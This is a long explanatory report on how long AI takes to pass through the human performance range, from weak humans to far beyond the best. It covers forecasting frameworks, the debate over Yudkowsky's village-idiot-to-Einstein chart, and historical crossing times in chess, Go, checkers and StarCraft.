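# How long AI takes to pass from weak human performance to far beyond the best humans

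## The window and how its two ends are defined

Artificial intelligence (AI) has overtaken people at many tasks, and doing so usually takes time. In chess, decades passed between the first program that could challenge a beginner and the first that could beat the world champion. Throughout that period, the best programs were better than some people and worse than others. This report is about how long AI takes to go from matching a weak human at something important to far exceeding the best one.

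The *human range* is the span on one task from weak human performance to the best human performance. The *crossing time* is how long AI takes to go from the bottom of that range to the top. The *window* is the crossing time plus the further time until AI is *clearly superhuman*, meaning so far above the best human that it wins whichever expert, test or conditions are chosen. People care about the window's length largely because during it they can still check the AI's work and learn how it fails.

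### Distance divided by speed

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses the relation time ≈ distance / average speed. Davidson applied it to the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it, but it works just as well for one game or one exam.

In an invented game, casual players rate 1000, the median professional rates 1600, the best player rates 2000, and AI gains 200 points a year. If "weak" means a casual player, the crossing from weak to best takes 5 years. If AI counts as clearly superhuman at 2400, it needs 2 more years, and the window is 7 years. If "weak" instead means the median professional, the crossing shrinks to 2 years and the window to 4, even though AI improves at the same rate.

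For AI in general, as opposed to one game, forecasters often measure distance in *effective compute*. Developers improve models partly by using more computation in training and partly by finding methods that need less of it, and effective compute combines both in one number. Davidson defines it as software times physical compute. If one arithmetic operation with 2025 methods achieves as much as ten with 2020 methods, the better methods count as a tenfold increase. Physical compute is the money spent times the operations each dollar buys, so the yearly growth rates of software, hardware and spending add up to the speed at which effective compute grows.

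Davidson's best guess for the distance was four orders of magnitude, or four tenfold increases. At half an order of magnitude a year, crossing it would take 8 years. A fuller model with more bottlenecks gave about 12 years, which fell to about 5 once the model included AI's own help with research. These forecasts are now dated, but they show how much the time depends on speed, since the distance was the same in each.

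The speed of AI progress does change. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the group's capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. A crossing time calculated from an average speed will be wrong if the speed changes like this during the crossing.

AI research gets singled out from other tasks because it produces better AI, so progress on it can speed up progress on everything else. There is some evidence that this is already happening. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported the findings of METR, an independent evaluator that investigated Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that AI capabilities were improving roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's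 own research work probably explained most of the acceleration.

### Who counts as weak

Human performance has no natural floor, so where "weak" begins is a choice, and sources differ. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that on most tasks human ability extends down to complete incapacity, as in comatose patients. For chess, AI Impacts starts from a beginner. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard for artificial general intelligence. The "Levels of AGI" ladder, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists it, starts with an unskilled human and then switches to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of *skilled* adults. Because the first step up that ladder changes the population being compared, it may be much larger than the later steps.

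Davidson says he has no very principled way to fix either end, and calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. He chose it because a few one-off successes, such as automated driving, could be enough to reach 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

Sometimes the available records determine how the ends of the window are defined. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project prompted by AI Impacts, tried to time AI's passage through the human range in several skills, but repeatedly lacked comparisons with people at some skill levels. It found that poker researchers had tested their programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, so nobody knows exactly when a program first passed a novice. For ImageNet, a contest in labelling images, the project started from a reported human error rate of 5.1%. It counted a program as a beginner at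 about twice that rate and as superhuman at half of it. This convention is workable, but the beginner level is calculated from the reported rate rather than measured by testing beginners.

### What to measure in

The invented game used Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Under the standard formula, a player 200 points ahead can expect about 76% of the available points, and a player 400 ahead about 91%. These percentages are the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top, which makes Elo a good measure of progress. Other game rankings are less even. AI Impacts notes that the top grades in Go seem to lie closer together than the lower ones, so counting grades would make the last part of the passage look longer than it is.

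Another fault of percentages is that they stop at 100. On MATH, a test of competition problems, a computer science PhD student scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, according to human results collected in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*. With only ten points left above the medallist, it would be hard to tell from an AI's score whether it was slightly better than that person or far better.

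Researchers who want to measure many skills on a common scale often use the *standard deviation*, a unit of spread. IQ tests, for example, set the average at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points. When scores follow a bell curve, a person one standard deviation above average scores higher than about 84% of people, and a person two above scores higher than about 98%. Only about 1 person in 740 is three or more above. A standard deviation is calculated for a particular population, so three standard deviations above the average member of the public is a very different level of mathematics from three above the average professional mathematician.

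Rank is a more intuitive measure than standard deviations, but the two diverge near the top. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses the example of a profession of 2 million people. Moving from the median to one standard deviation above it means overtaking roughly 700,000 colleagues, while moving from four standard deviations to five means overtaking about 60, after which nobody is left to overtake. To extend rank past the best person, Redwood Research imagines picking the best person from ten Earths, then a hundred, and so on.

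The choice between rank and standard deviations matters a good deal once AI leaves the human range. Redwood Research considers adding six orders of magnitude of effective compute to AI that starts near the level of the best researchers. If each tenfold increase improves the AI's rank 20-fold, the AI ends up about as good as the best person from a million Earths, which on a bell curve is only about 2 standard deviations above the best real person. If each tenfold increase instead adds 1.2 standard deviations, the group's rough guess, the AI ends up about 6 above, three times as far for the same increase in compute. Redwood Research suspects that rank fits better right around the top humans and standard deviations fit better beyond them, though it describes the exercise as speculative.

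AI companies also follow a scale that isn't a score on any human task. *Pretraining loss*, often expressed as perplexity, measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training; lower is better. OpenAI, which proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that there be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. It is an odd sort of IQ. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives figures from Kaplan's post for three OpenAI models:

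| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Loss barely changed between the first model and the last, although the index changed a great deal. OpenAI acknowledges this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and adds that nobody knows how low loss can go, so equal steps in loss may not be equal steps in ability.

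### Who counts as best, and how far above

The top of the range could be one champion, a typical expert or a team. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has put numbers on several of these by placing groups of people on the same scale as AI models, using scores from technical and scientific tests. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* gives an average speed for leading models on this kind of scale, about 0.6 units a year. Dividing one by the other gives the time from the average human to each possible top:

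| Group | Score | Years from average human at 0.6 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 0 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 1.7 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 3.3 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 4.0 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 6.6 |

Ending the window at the top performer rather than the ordinary expert doubles the crossing time. The Lab estimates that AI passed the average human in late 2022 and projects October 2027 for the top performer. That is just under 5 years, which implies a speed closer to 0.8 units a year. The real date for the top performer is probably earlier, given that the strongest model in the Lab's data was GPT-5 and that METR found progress accelerating.

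The ordering at the top, where a committee scores below an individual, is shaky because the groups took different tests and most groups have only two to four results. A worse problem arose lower down when the Lab included all 38 of its tests. Average humans came out above the experts, because the average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests that people find easy and AI finds hard. The Lab got a sensible order by dropping 8 of them.

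Even once "the best human" is defined, "superhuman" can mean a small lead or a very large one. The top level in *Levels of AGI* requires outperforming 100% of humans, by any margin. *Relative ability*, a reference page on AI terms, reserves "superhuman" for an AI that always wins, and dates that in chess to 2006, about ten years after programs played at the level of exceptional humans. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares AI with teams of experts and, among other conditions, suggests a lead of two standard errors. This condition establishes that the AI is ahead, but not that it is far ahead, because a standard error measures uncertainty about an average and shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With 100 tasks, the AI's lead has to be a fifth of the task-to-task spread, but with 10,000 tasks, a fiftieth is enough.

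The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets a much more demanding threshold. It defines superintelligence as AI whose gap above the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the best person is 5 standard deviations above the median professional, superintelligence is 10 above the best person, or 15 above the median. Redwood Research guesses that human variation ends at around 7 to 9 standard deviations, so no person could reach 15, and the bell curve has to be extrapolated beyond the human range.

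In the invented game, the median professional is rated 1600 and the best player 2000. Superintelligence begins at 2800, which is twice that 400-point gap above the best player. AI gets there 4 years after passing the champion, so a window that starts from the median professional lasts 6 years instead of the previous 4. The rule's advantage is that the upper end moves with the spread of human skill on each task. Its drawback is that any uncertainty about the median professional's rating doubles at the upper end. The AI Futures Project therefore defines that person carefully, as the median we would see if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained professionally for the task. That person is probably weaker than the real median professional, who chose the job and got hired. If the rating were 1400 instead of 1600, superintelligence would begin at 3200.

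### Whether cost and speed count

An AI that matches the best engineer's work but is far slower and more expensive has reached the top of the range in quality, but not in speed or cost. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) included all three in its target, defining a "superhuman coder" as an AI that does any coding task that the leading company's best engineer does "while being much faster and cheaper". This meant matching a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, each sped up 30 times, with 30 copies of each. The AI Futures Project later switched its headline milestone to the Automated Coder, which only has to replace the company's human coders while using 5% of its computing supply. A forecast for the Automated Coder will be earlier than one for the superhuman coder, even if the forecaster's views haven't changed.

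Davidson includes cost differently. By his definition, AI can "readily" automate a task only if organisations would profit from switching to AI and could do so within a year, and if there is enough computing power to run all the copies needed. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* applies the same price caps to the human experts and the AI.

Redwood Research lists quality, speed and number of copies separately, which seems the clearest approach. It guesses that when AI fully takes over AI research, there will be 20,000 copies, each about as good as the tenth-best human researcher and working 50 times as fast. Together they would do the work of a million researchers. On quality alone, that AI would still be within the human range.

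## How wide the range of human ability is

One old forecast is that AI will cross the human range almost at once, because the range is tiny. The best-known version is in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He drew intelligence as a long line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, the last two almost touching, and a long stretch to their right. He argued that we tend to picture the line as running only from the village idiot to Einstein because we deal socially only with other humans.

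Yudkowsky's reason is that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by some minor genetic "engine tweaks". A chimp's brain differs far more from either of theirs, and Yudkowsky thinks a chimp couldn't tell the two people apart. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he disagreed. He thought Einstein belonged far to the right.

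The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar diagram in *Superintelligence* (2014) to forecast that building a machine as smart as the village idiot would almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it was much smarter than any human. He quoted Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI slowly passes mice and chimpanzees while people still call it dumb because it can't speak fluently or write science papers, and then passes Einstein within about a month. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the same idea with hypothetical dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030, it might reach an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

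Some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a fast crossing didn't depend on brains. He imagined an AI that understood text about as well as a ten-year-old but read at machine speed. Within a few weeks it would read the whole Library of Congress and know more than any person alive. An AI can only make that jump if it reaches human level before it has done most of its reading. But developers trained language models on much of the internet before the models reached human level, and that reading is largely how they got there.

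The anatomical argument has a weakness too, because the line in Yudkowsky's diagram has no label. One early reader of his essay pointed out that a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a list of shared parts would put the mouse next to Einstein as well. Another reader, Anna Salamon, suggested that the diagram mixed two scales, one for how much design work a mind takes and one for how much that mind can accomplish. The distance from chimp to human is clearly much larger than any distance between humans on the scale of design work, because evolution took far longer to produce it, but this is less obvious on the scale of accomplishment. Yudkowsky agreed that the scales were different but doubted that they would diverge very much. He also warned that anyone can choose a scale that puts Einstein far ahead, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity.

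### How much better the best people are

The research project AI Impacts found that the best people often accomplish many times more than mediocre ones. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Programmers reportedly differ by a factor of ten too, though people dispute that figure. In one year of the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. All these people were good enough to be in their field, so the gap between the best and the average member of the public is presumably larger.

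Simpler abilities vary much less. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities that have a natural unit, such as running, and found that the best were often only two or three times as good as the worst. AI Impacts similarly reports that the fastest people run about twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres and about four times as fast over a mile.

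Small differences in simple abilities can produce large differences in results, so Shockley and Wechsler may both be right. Suppose a research project has eight steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A strong researcher gets each step right 90% of the time, and a weak one 60% of the time. The strong researcher is 1.5 times as likely to get each step right, but about 26 times as likely to finish the project (43% against 1.7%). How wide the range between them is depends on whether we count steps or finished projects.

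Ideally, we would compare mice, chimps and people on the same test. The closest I can offer is a 1960s psychology experiment on the oddity problem, in which subjects learn to pick the odd one out of a set of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn it, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. Measured in trials saved, the step from chimps to children (550) is a little smaller than the step from children to the best humans (622). The human range looks wider still as a ratio: the children learned 1.7 times as fast as the chimps, and the best humans 5.5 times as fast as the children. These results make it hard to insist that the gap between humans must be trivial on any scale not chosen to exaggerate it. But this is a single old experiment, and it probably overstates the range among adults, because the slowest human learners were small children who would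 improve with age.

### Broken rocket cars

Even if the brains of the slowest and sharpest people are almost identical, it might not be easy to get an AI from one level to the other. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, illustrates this with a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. Suppose you are building your own car, and it is nearly as fast as the slowest one in the yard. The similarity among the cars in the yard doesn't mean that yours will soon be as fast as the best of them.

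It won't, because the slow rocket car is a fast rocket car with a broken fuel tank. Nearly all the design work for high speed is already in it, while your car has none, and an afternoon of repairs would make it fast. Grace compares that afternoon with the two centuries it took to get from the first cars to rocket cars. Similarly, a person with a severe cognitive impairment may have an excellently designed brain with some damage, whereas an AI that scores equally badly may simply be badly designed.

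Grace then uses genetics to explain why people would differ in intelligence whether or not intelligence is easy to engineer. New mutations appear in every generation, and some make brains work worse. People who carry more of these harmful mutations leave slightly fewer descendants, so natural selection slowly removes them. The number of harmful mutations in the population settles at the level where selection removes them as fast as new ones appear. People inherit different numbers of them, and so differ in ability.

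An example with invented numbers illustrates what the spread depends on. Suppose each child gets one new harmful mutation on average, and each mutation a person carries reduces their expected number of descendants by 1%. The population then settles at about 100 harmful mutations per person (1 divided by 0.01). By chance, most people will carry between 80 and 120. If each mutation lowers a person's score on some test of ability by one point, a person with 80 will outscore a person with 120 by 40 points.

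That 40-point spread came from the rate of new mutations, the strength of selection and the damage each mutation does. People would differ by 40 points whether the next improvement to the brain were easy or nearly impossible to engineer, so we can't infer that difficulty from the spread. Grace allows, however, that human variation would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

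Grace had joked that dead brains closely resemble live ones, yet AI passed the level of a dead human years ago and did not then quickly surpass living humans. One reader objected that dead brains lack electrical activity, which matters most. Grace replied that this was the point, since brains can look alike and still differ in ways that matter. The same reader asked whether computers might also be faulty copies of a good design, with faults that somebody could quickly fix. Grace thought it would be strange for a field that gets so much effort to have a good design but only broken copies of it.

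The mutation argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it isn't evidence that the crossing will be slow. AI Impacts accepts that this applies to its own figures, and says we can't conclude much about the pace of AI from human variation without knowing where that variation comes from. For example, if we found that people become substantially smarter by spending more energy on thinking, this would suggest that simply making AI systems bigger would help them a lot.

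### Why AI spent so long in the human range

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's records of chess, where programs took decades to improve from weak play to the level of the best players. He thought mutations might well explain why people differ, but the difference between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him immeasurably greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein. If so, AI should have spent most of its time below the human range and very little inside it. Alexander tried several explanations for why it hadn't.

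The first was that human brains aren't built for chess. The brain does the many fast calculations needed to catch a ball without effort, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a few operations a second however fast the computer is. If people play chess in this roundabout way, the worst players will be about as bad as possible, while the best have found some way to use more of the brain. The range would then be wide for chess and narrow for things that brains evolved to do.

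Alexander thought driving counted against this. It relies on recognising objects and coordinating movement, which brains are built for, but in 2017 self-driving cars appeared to have stopped improving at a level between the worst and best human drivers.

Perhaps a computer is never at a human level. It might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, with an average that happens to fall among human scores. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person and never gets lost, but has struggled with ice and with animals running into the road. Alexander believed this but found it odd that such averages fell within the human range so often. One of his readers had a good explanation, which is that we often see close results because people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance. Nobody organises a match in compiling spreadsheets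 or charming voters.

This selection effect must explain some of the pattern, but it can't explain all of it. It explains why people studied chess while programs were competitive, but not why that period lasted so long.

Alexander's last explanation, which he found the most shocking and the best fit, is that humans may be so far above other animals that even the variation among humans is large by comparison. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that gains 4 points a year reaches the chimp after 5 years and the village idiot after 12 and a half, but doesn't reach Einstein until year 50. It spends three quarters of those 50 years in the human range, even though every human is far smarter than any chimp.

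Brain measurements don't settle whether the real numbers are anything like this. On one index that compares brain size with body size, mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (five times, against three), but the step from chimp to human is larger in points (5, against 2). In one sample of 46 adult men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. Chimp brains range from 275 to 500, so the gap between the largest chimp brain and the smallest man's is 550, surprisingly close to the 450 spread among the men. But volume is a weak guide to intelligence, and Alexander expects that most harmful mutations make a brain less efficient without making it smaller.

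Even if the human range is wide, AI could still cross it quickly. If evolution took humans that far beyond chimps in a short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, also from 2015, Grace roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain might add about 300 Elo points at chess, compared with 30 to 60 for doubling a chess program's hardware. Grace called the correlations behind the 300-point figure problematic but suggestive.

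### Training or general ability

A commenter on Grace's post raises a problem that seems to me more serious for anyone who wants to use the chess evidence to forecast AI in general. A chess champion is both talented and extremely well trained, and a beginner may be neither, so the distance between them could be almost entirely training. The commenter imagines a language model trained first on general text and then on questions about British history. The second stage improves its history scores enormously without making it much more intelligent. Without that stage, the same improvement might have taken 20 years of AI progress, but we would learn from those 20 years about the value of studying history, and little about the range of general ability.

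People have become much more capable through training while their brains stayed the same. A thousand years ago the median person couldn't write or do arithmetic, and schooling changed that. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2008. He imagined a virus that killed enough clever people to lower the whole distribution of intelligence by one standard deviation, and argued that the next generation would still have physicists. Some would be people who in our world would have managed a McDonald's, but teachers would have treated them as bright from an early age and sent them to university.

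Suppose that in the invented game from earlier, the first 600 of the 1000 points between casual players and the best player come entirely from training. The range of talent is then only 400 points, and AI crosses it in 2 years instead of 5. The true figure is probably in between, because professionals are also more talented than casual players before any training. The AI Futures Project's definition of the median professional is one way to take training out of the comparison. Competitive games may also be unusual. As the commenter notes, people may have chosen games like chess partly because practice improves play so much.

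AI Impacts concedes that general intelligence might behave differently from board games for this reason. The objection doesn't change how long past crossings took. Chess programs had to make up for the champion's training as well as talent, and that took decades. But the objection does undermine using those decades to predict how quickly an AI that picks up many skills at once would cross the human range. A fair test would compare people with the same amount of task-specific training, perhaps none, and measure how long AI takes to get from the level of the weakest to that of the best.

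### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 a user of X wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the "tiny gap" chart was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism", but said he had won the one clear bet his peers had made against him on this subject. He added that the passage had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably only reached the village idiot's level with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

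Readers then disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Some had always taken the diagram to be about the huge range of ability above Einstein, on which recent progress has little bearing. Yudkowsky clarified that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, but that he wasn't withdrawing anything about the range above Einstein.

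Two claims are in dispute, one about the size of the gap in ability between people and one about how long AI takes to cross it. The time also depends on how fast AI progresses, so a small gap can take years to cross and a large one only months. The concession was about time, so it doesn't show that Einstein's brain is much harder to design than the village idiot's.

The original forecast was badly wrong about timing. Seven per cent of 75 years is about 5 years and 3 months, or 63 times the month in the passage that Bostrom quoted. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had described a fast rise in AI's ability as taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades. A former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, recalled that people there expected AI to go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within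 days, weeks or months. Five years is far longer than those people had in mind, though it is short compared with the history of AI, and someone new to the discussion might think it vindicates the old forecast.

The 7% may also understate the gap, because it is a share of the years and not of the distance. AI developers have had much more money and computing power in recent years than in the 1950s. If AI improved only twice as fast during those 5 years as it did on average before them, it covered about 13% of the total distance in that time.

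Others thought it was too early to judge the forecast. One participant pointed out that until December 2024 the best language models barely reasoned, and that about eight months later two of them had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the crossing is counted from 2024, as Yudkowsky suggested it might be, then it was still in its early stages when he made his concession, and it could take well under 5 years, though not as little as a month.

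### Whether imitation explains the delay

Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the 2025 discussion, defended the chart by arguing that language models are a special case because developers train them to imitate human writing. The internet has plenty of ordinary people's writing, so the models quickly reach roughly human level, but progress then becomes very slow because it is very hard to collect enough examples of brilliant thinking. On this view, a shortage of good data causes the long stay in the human range, so the delay is weak evidence of how far ordinary people are from Einstein. An AI that didn't depend on imitation might still cross that range as fast as the chart suggested.

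Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the measurements show no such slowdown. He pointed to the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons kept growing smoothly after GPT-4, when developers stopped relying so heavily on ever-larger imitation training, and if anything they grew somewhat faster. The speed-up that Epoch AI found from April 2024 supports Greenblatt, because if running out of human examples had drastically slowed progress, the slowdown should have appeared at about that time.

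Ruthenis clarified that the slowdown he meant comes after a training run. A single run takes a model from random output to roughly human ability in months, he said, but each further improvement needs new research by people, which takes years. Greenblatt accepted that imitation training might be giving smaller returns than it used to, but maintained that performance had kept rising steadily as developers added computing power and other resources.

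As another participant noticed, the two men mostly agreed about the growth rates but looked at different spans of time. Greenblatt compared each model with the one before it, while Ruthenis compared what happened during a training run with everything that came afterwards. Greenblatt's evidence seems enough to reject the idea that progress between models stalled at human level, but it can't rule out that a future method would take an AI from nothing to far beyond Einstein in one run.

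A related defence is that language models make up for modest intelligence with enormous knowledge. They have read far more than any person, but they need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. If extra knowledge improves performance more slowly than extra intelligence would, AI will take longer to cross the human range than the chart implied, even if only a small difference in the brain separates an idiot from a genius. Supporters of this view point out that a person improves much more from a thousand games of chess or Go than an AI does. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because game-playing AI can generate practice games with almost no effort, so researchers have had little reason to make it learn from few of them. Its networks are also far smaller than a human brain, and larger networks generally learn more from each example.

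Games also provide a real case of the single-run crossing that Ruthenis described. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, and went from random moves to beyond the best humans within hours. The first programs to play at the level of a weak human had appeared decades earlier. AlphaZero's hours of training don't include the time researchers spent during those decades finding out how to build it.

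## Chess, Go and other games

Games give the longest records of AI passing through the human range, because ratings and match results measure players' skill. In 2020 AI Impacts published case studies of chess, Go, checkers and the real-time war game StarCraft. Grace had earlier estimated that AI took about two decades to pass through the human range in backgammon, but gave no dates.

| Game | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years |
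|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program rated about 800 | 2006: a program rated above every human | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987: better than beginners | 2017: beats the top-ranked player | more than 30 |
| Checkers | about 1956: beats novices | 1994: draws six games with the best player | about 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998: beats new players | 2018: beats a strong professional | about 20 |
| Backgammon | no date | no date | about 20 |

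Poker has no row because its starting date is unknown, though Grace thought it had progressed similarly.

### How good the dates are

The chess figure in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts from an unsourced diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which gives a 1957 program a rating of about 800, a beginner's level. Another unsourced chart puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950, which is hard to believe, since the first complete chess program dates from about 1957. That program is probably the one in Moravec's diagram, in which case AI played at beginner level as soon as it could play a whole game.

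The figure of 800 may be too high. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that ten years later, the first program to enter a tournament drew one game and lost four. Even if the rise from weak play to far beyond the best humans had started then, it would have taken 39 years.

The end date comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rated the program Rybka 1.2 at 2902 in 2006. The best human rating at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2851, and Magnus Carlsen later reached 2882, perhaps partly by learning from AI. The association rates programs by playing them against each other, so its ratings may not match human ones. Pohl (2026), who tests chess programs, calls his ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks superhuman programs no longer have realistic human ratings. Programs were gaining a little over 40 points a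 year, so a mismatch of 100 points would move the end date by two or three years.

The early evidence for Go is weaker. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses from a Go wiki and from David Fotland, who wrote a champion program. Early Go programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings. According to these guesses, programs had passed beginners by 1987, but Grace couldn't tell how much earlier this happened.

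The end of the crossing in Go is more certain. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match. Three games are too few to establish who is stronger, but in October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Under the Elo formula, the new version would be at least Ke Jie's equal even if the May version could beat him in only 11% of games.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) treats 1994 as the year AI finished crossing the human range in checkers. That year the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Chinook took the title without ever having defeated him. Tinsley was far better than even his closest rivals, so Chinook may have passed everyone else some years earlier. At the lower end of the range, a program by Arthur Samuel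 could beat novices by 1956, when he demonstrated it on television. In 1962 it beat a man whom IBM called one of the country's foremost players, though he didn't win his state championship until four years later. AI Impacts took most of these dates from Wikipedia, found discrepancies there, and considers them somewhat unreliable.

StarCraft has the weakest evidence for both its start and end dates. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases the start date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. They thought a program could have beaten a new player without cheating ever since the game came out in 1998. The end date is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional known as MaNa 5–0, but at StarCraft II, a later game. MaNa had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so AlphaStar had reached a high professional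 level but not necessarily the top.

Even that result is disputed. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it controlled the game faster and more accurately than any person can. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees. DeepMind then limited a later version to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move its view around the map as people do. According to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, this version outperformed 99.8% of players, which leaves 1 player in 500 at or above its level. A full crossing under human-like conditions therefore takes more than 20 years.

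### Deep Blue and the time allowed per move

Many people would say that AI finished crossing the range of human chess ability in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3½ points to 2½. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the same date, although the case study uses 2006.

A six-game match is a small sample. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each wins such a match about 39% of the time. Deep Blue's win showed that it played at about Kasparov's level, but not that it would have had the higher rating over hundreds of games.

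Deep Blue was also a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. The best programs on ordinary computers were still rated several hundred points below Kasparov. The Swedish association tests programs on standard hardware, so its 2006 date is for a machine that an ordinary player could own. If the question is only when any computer could compete with the champion, 1997 is a reasonable date, and the crossing took 40 years instead of 49.

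The date when programs overtake people also depends on how long the players have to think. A chess program searches a tree of possible moves that grows exponentially with the number of turns it looks ahead. In an example from Thompson and colleagues, with ten possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. People examine far fewer lines but choose them better, so they traditionally made better use of extra time. Programs therefore became competitive in fast games first, and people kept their advantage longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move.

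We can roughly convert thinking time into years of progress. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and that chess programs improved by an average of 37.6 points a year. Giving a program ten times as long per move, while its human opponent gets no extra time, is like giving it a computer ten times as fast, which by these figures equals about six and a half years of progress.

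### How much of the chess crossing was hardware

An Elo rating of 800 is about 2,050 points below Kasparov's 2851. Grace estimates that each doubling of hardware adds 30 to 60 points. If hardware doubles every 18 months, closing the gap this way would take 34 doublings, or 51 years, at 60 points per doubling, and 68 doublings, or about 103 years, at 30 points.

The crossing took 49 years, enough time for about 33 doublings of computing power. Hardware's share of the 2,050-point gain depends heavily on how many points each doubling added, which we know only to within a factor of two. At 60 points per doubling, hardware supplied about 1,960 points, nearly the whole gain. At 30 points, it supplied about 980, so better software must have supplied more than half.

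Thompson and colleagues' result works out at 73 points per doubling of computing power, which would make hardware even more important. But the computing power that chess programs used grew by only 38% a year, doubling about every 26 months. Over 49 years, this gives roughly 1,660 points, or four fifths of the range.

I suspect this is too high. Software was improving over the same decades, but the fit between ratings and computing power has no separate term for it, so some of the gains from software are counted as gains from hardware. A cleaner method is to keep an old program and change only the computer. *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* did this with Stockfish 3, a leading program from 2013. Eight times as much computing power, about what eight years of better processors provided, raised its rating by 189 points, or 63 per doubling. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much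 computing power to match the 2021 version. The author concluded that hardware explained 30–50% of the progress in those years and software the other 50–70%.

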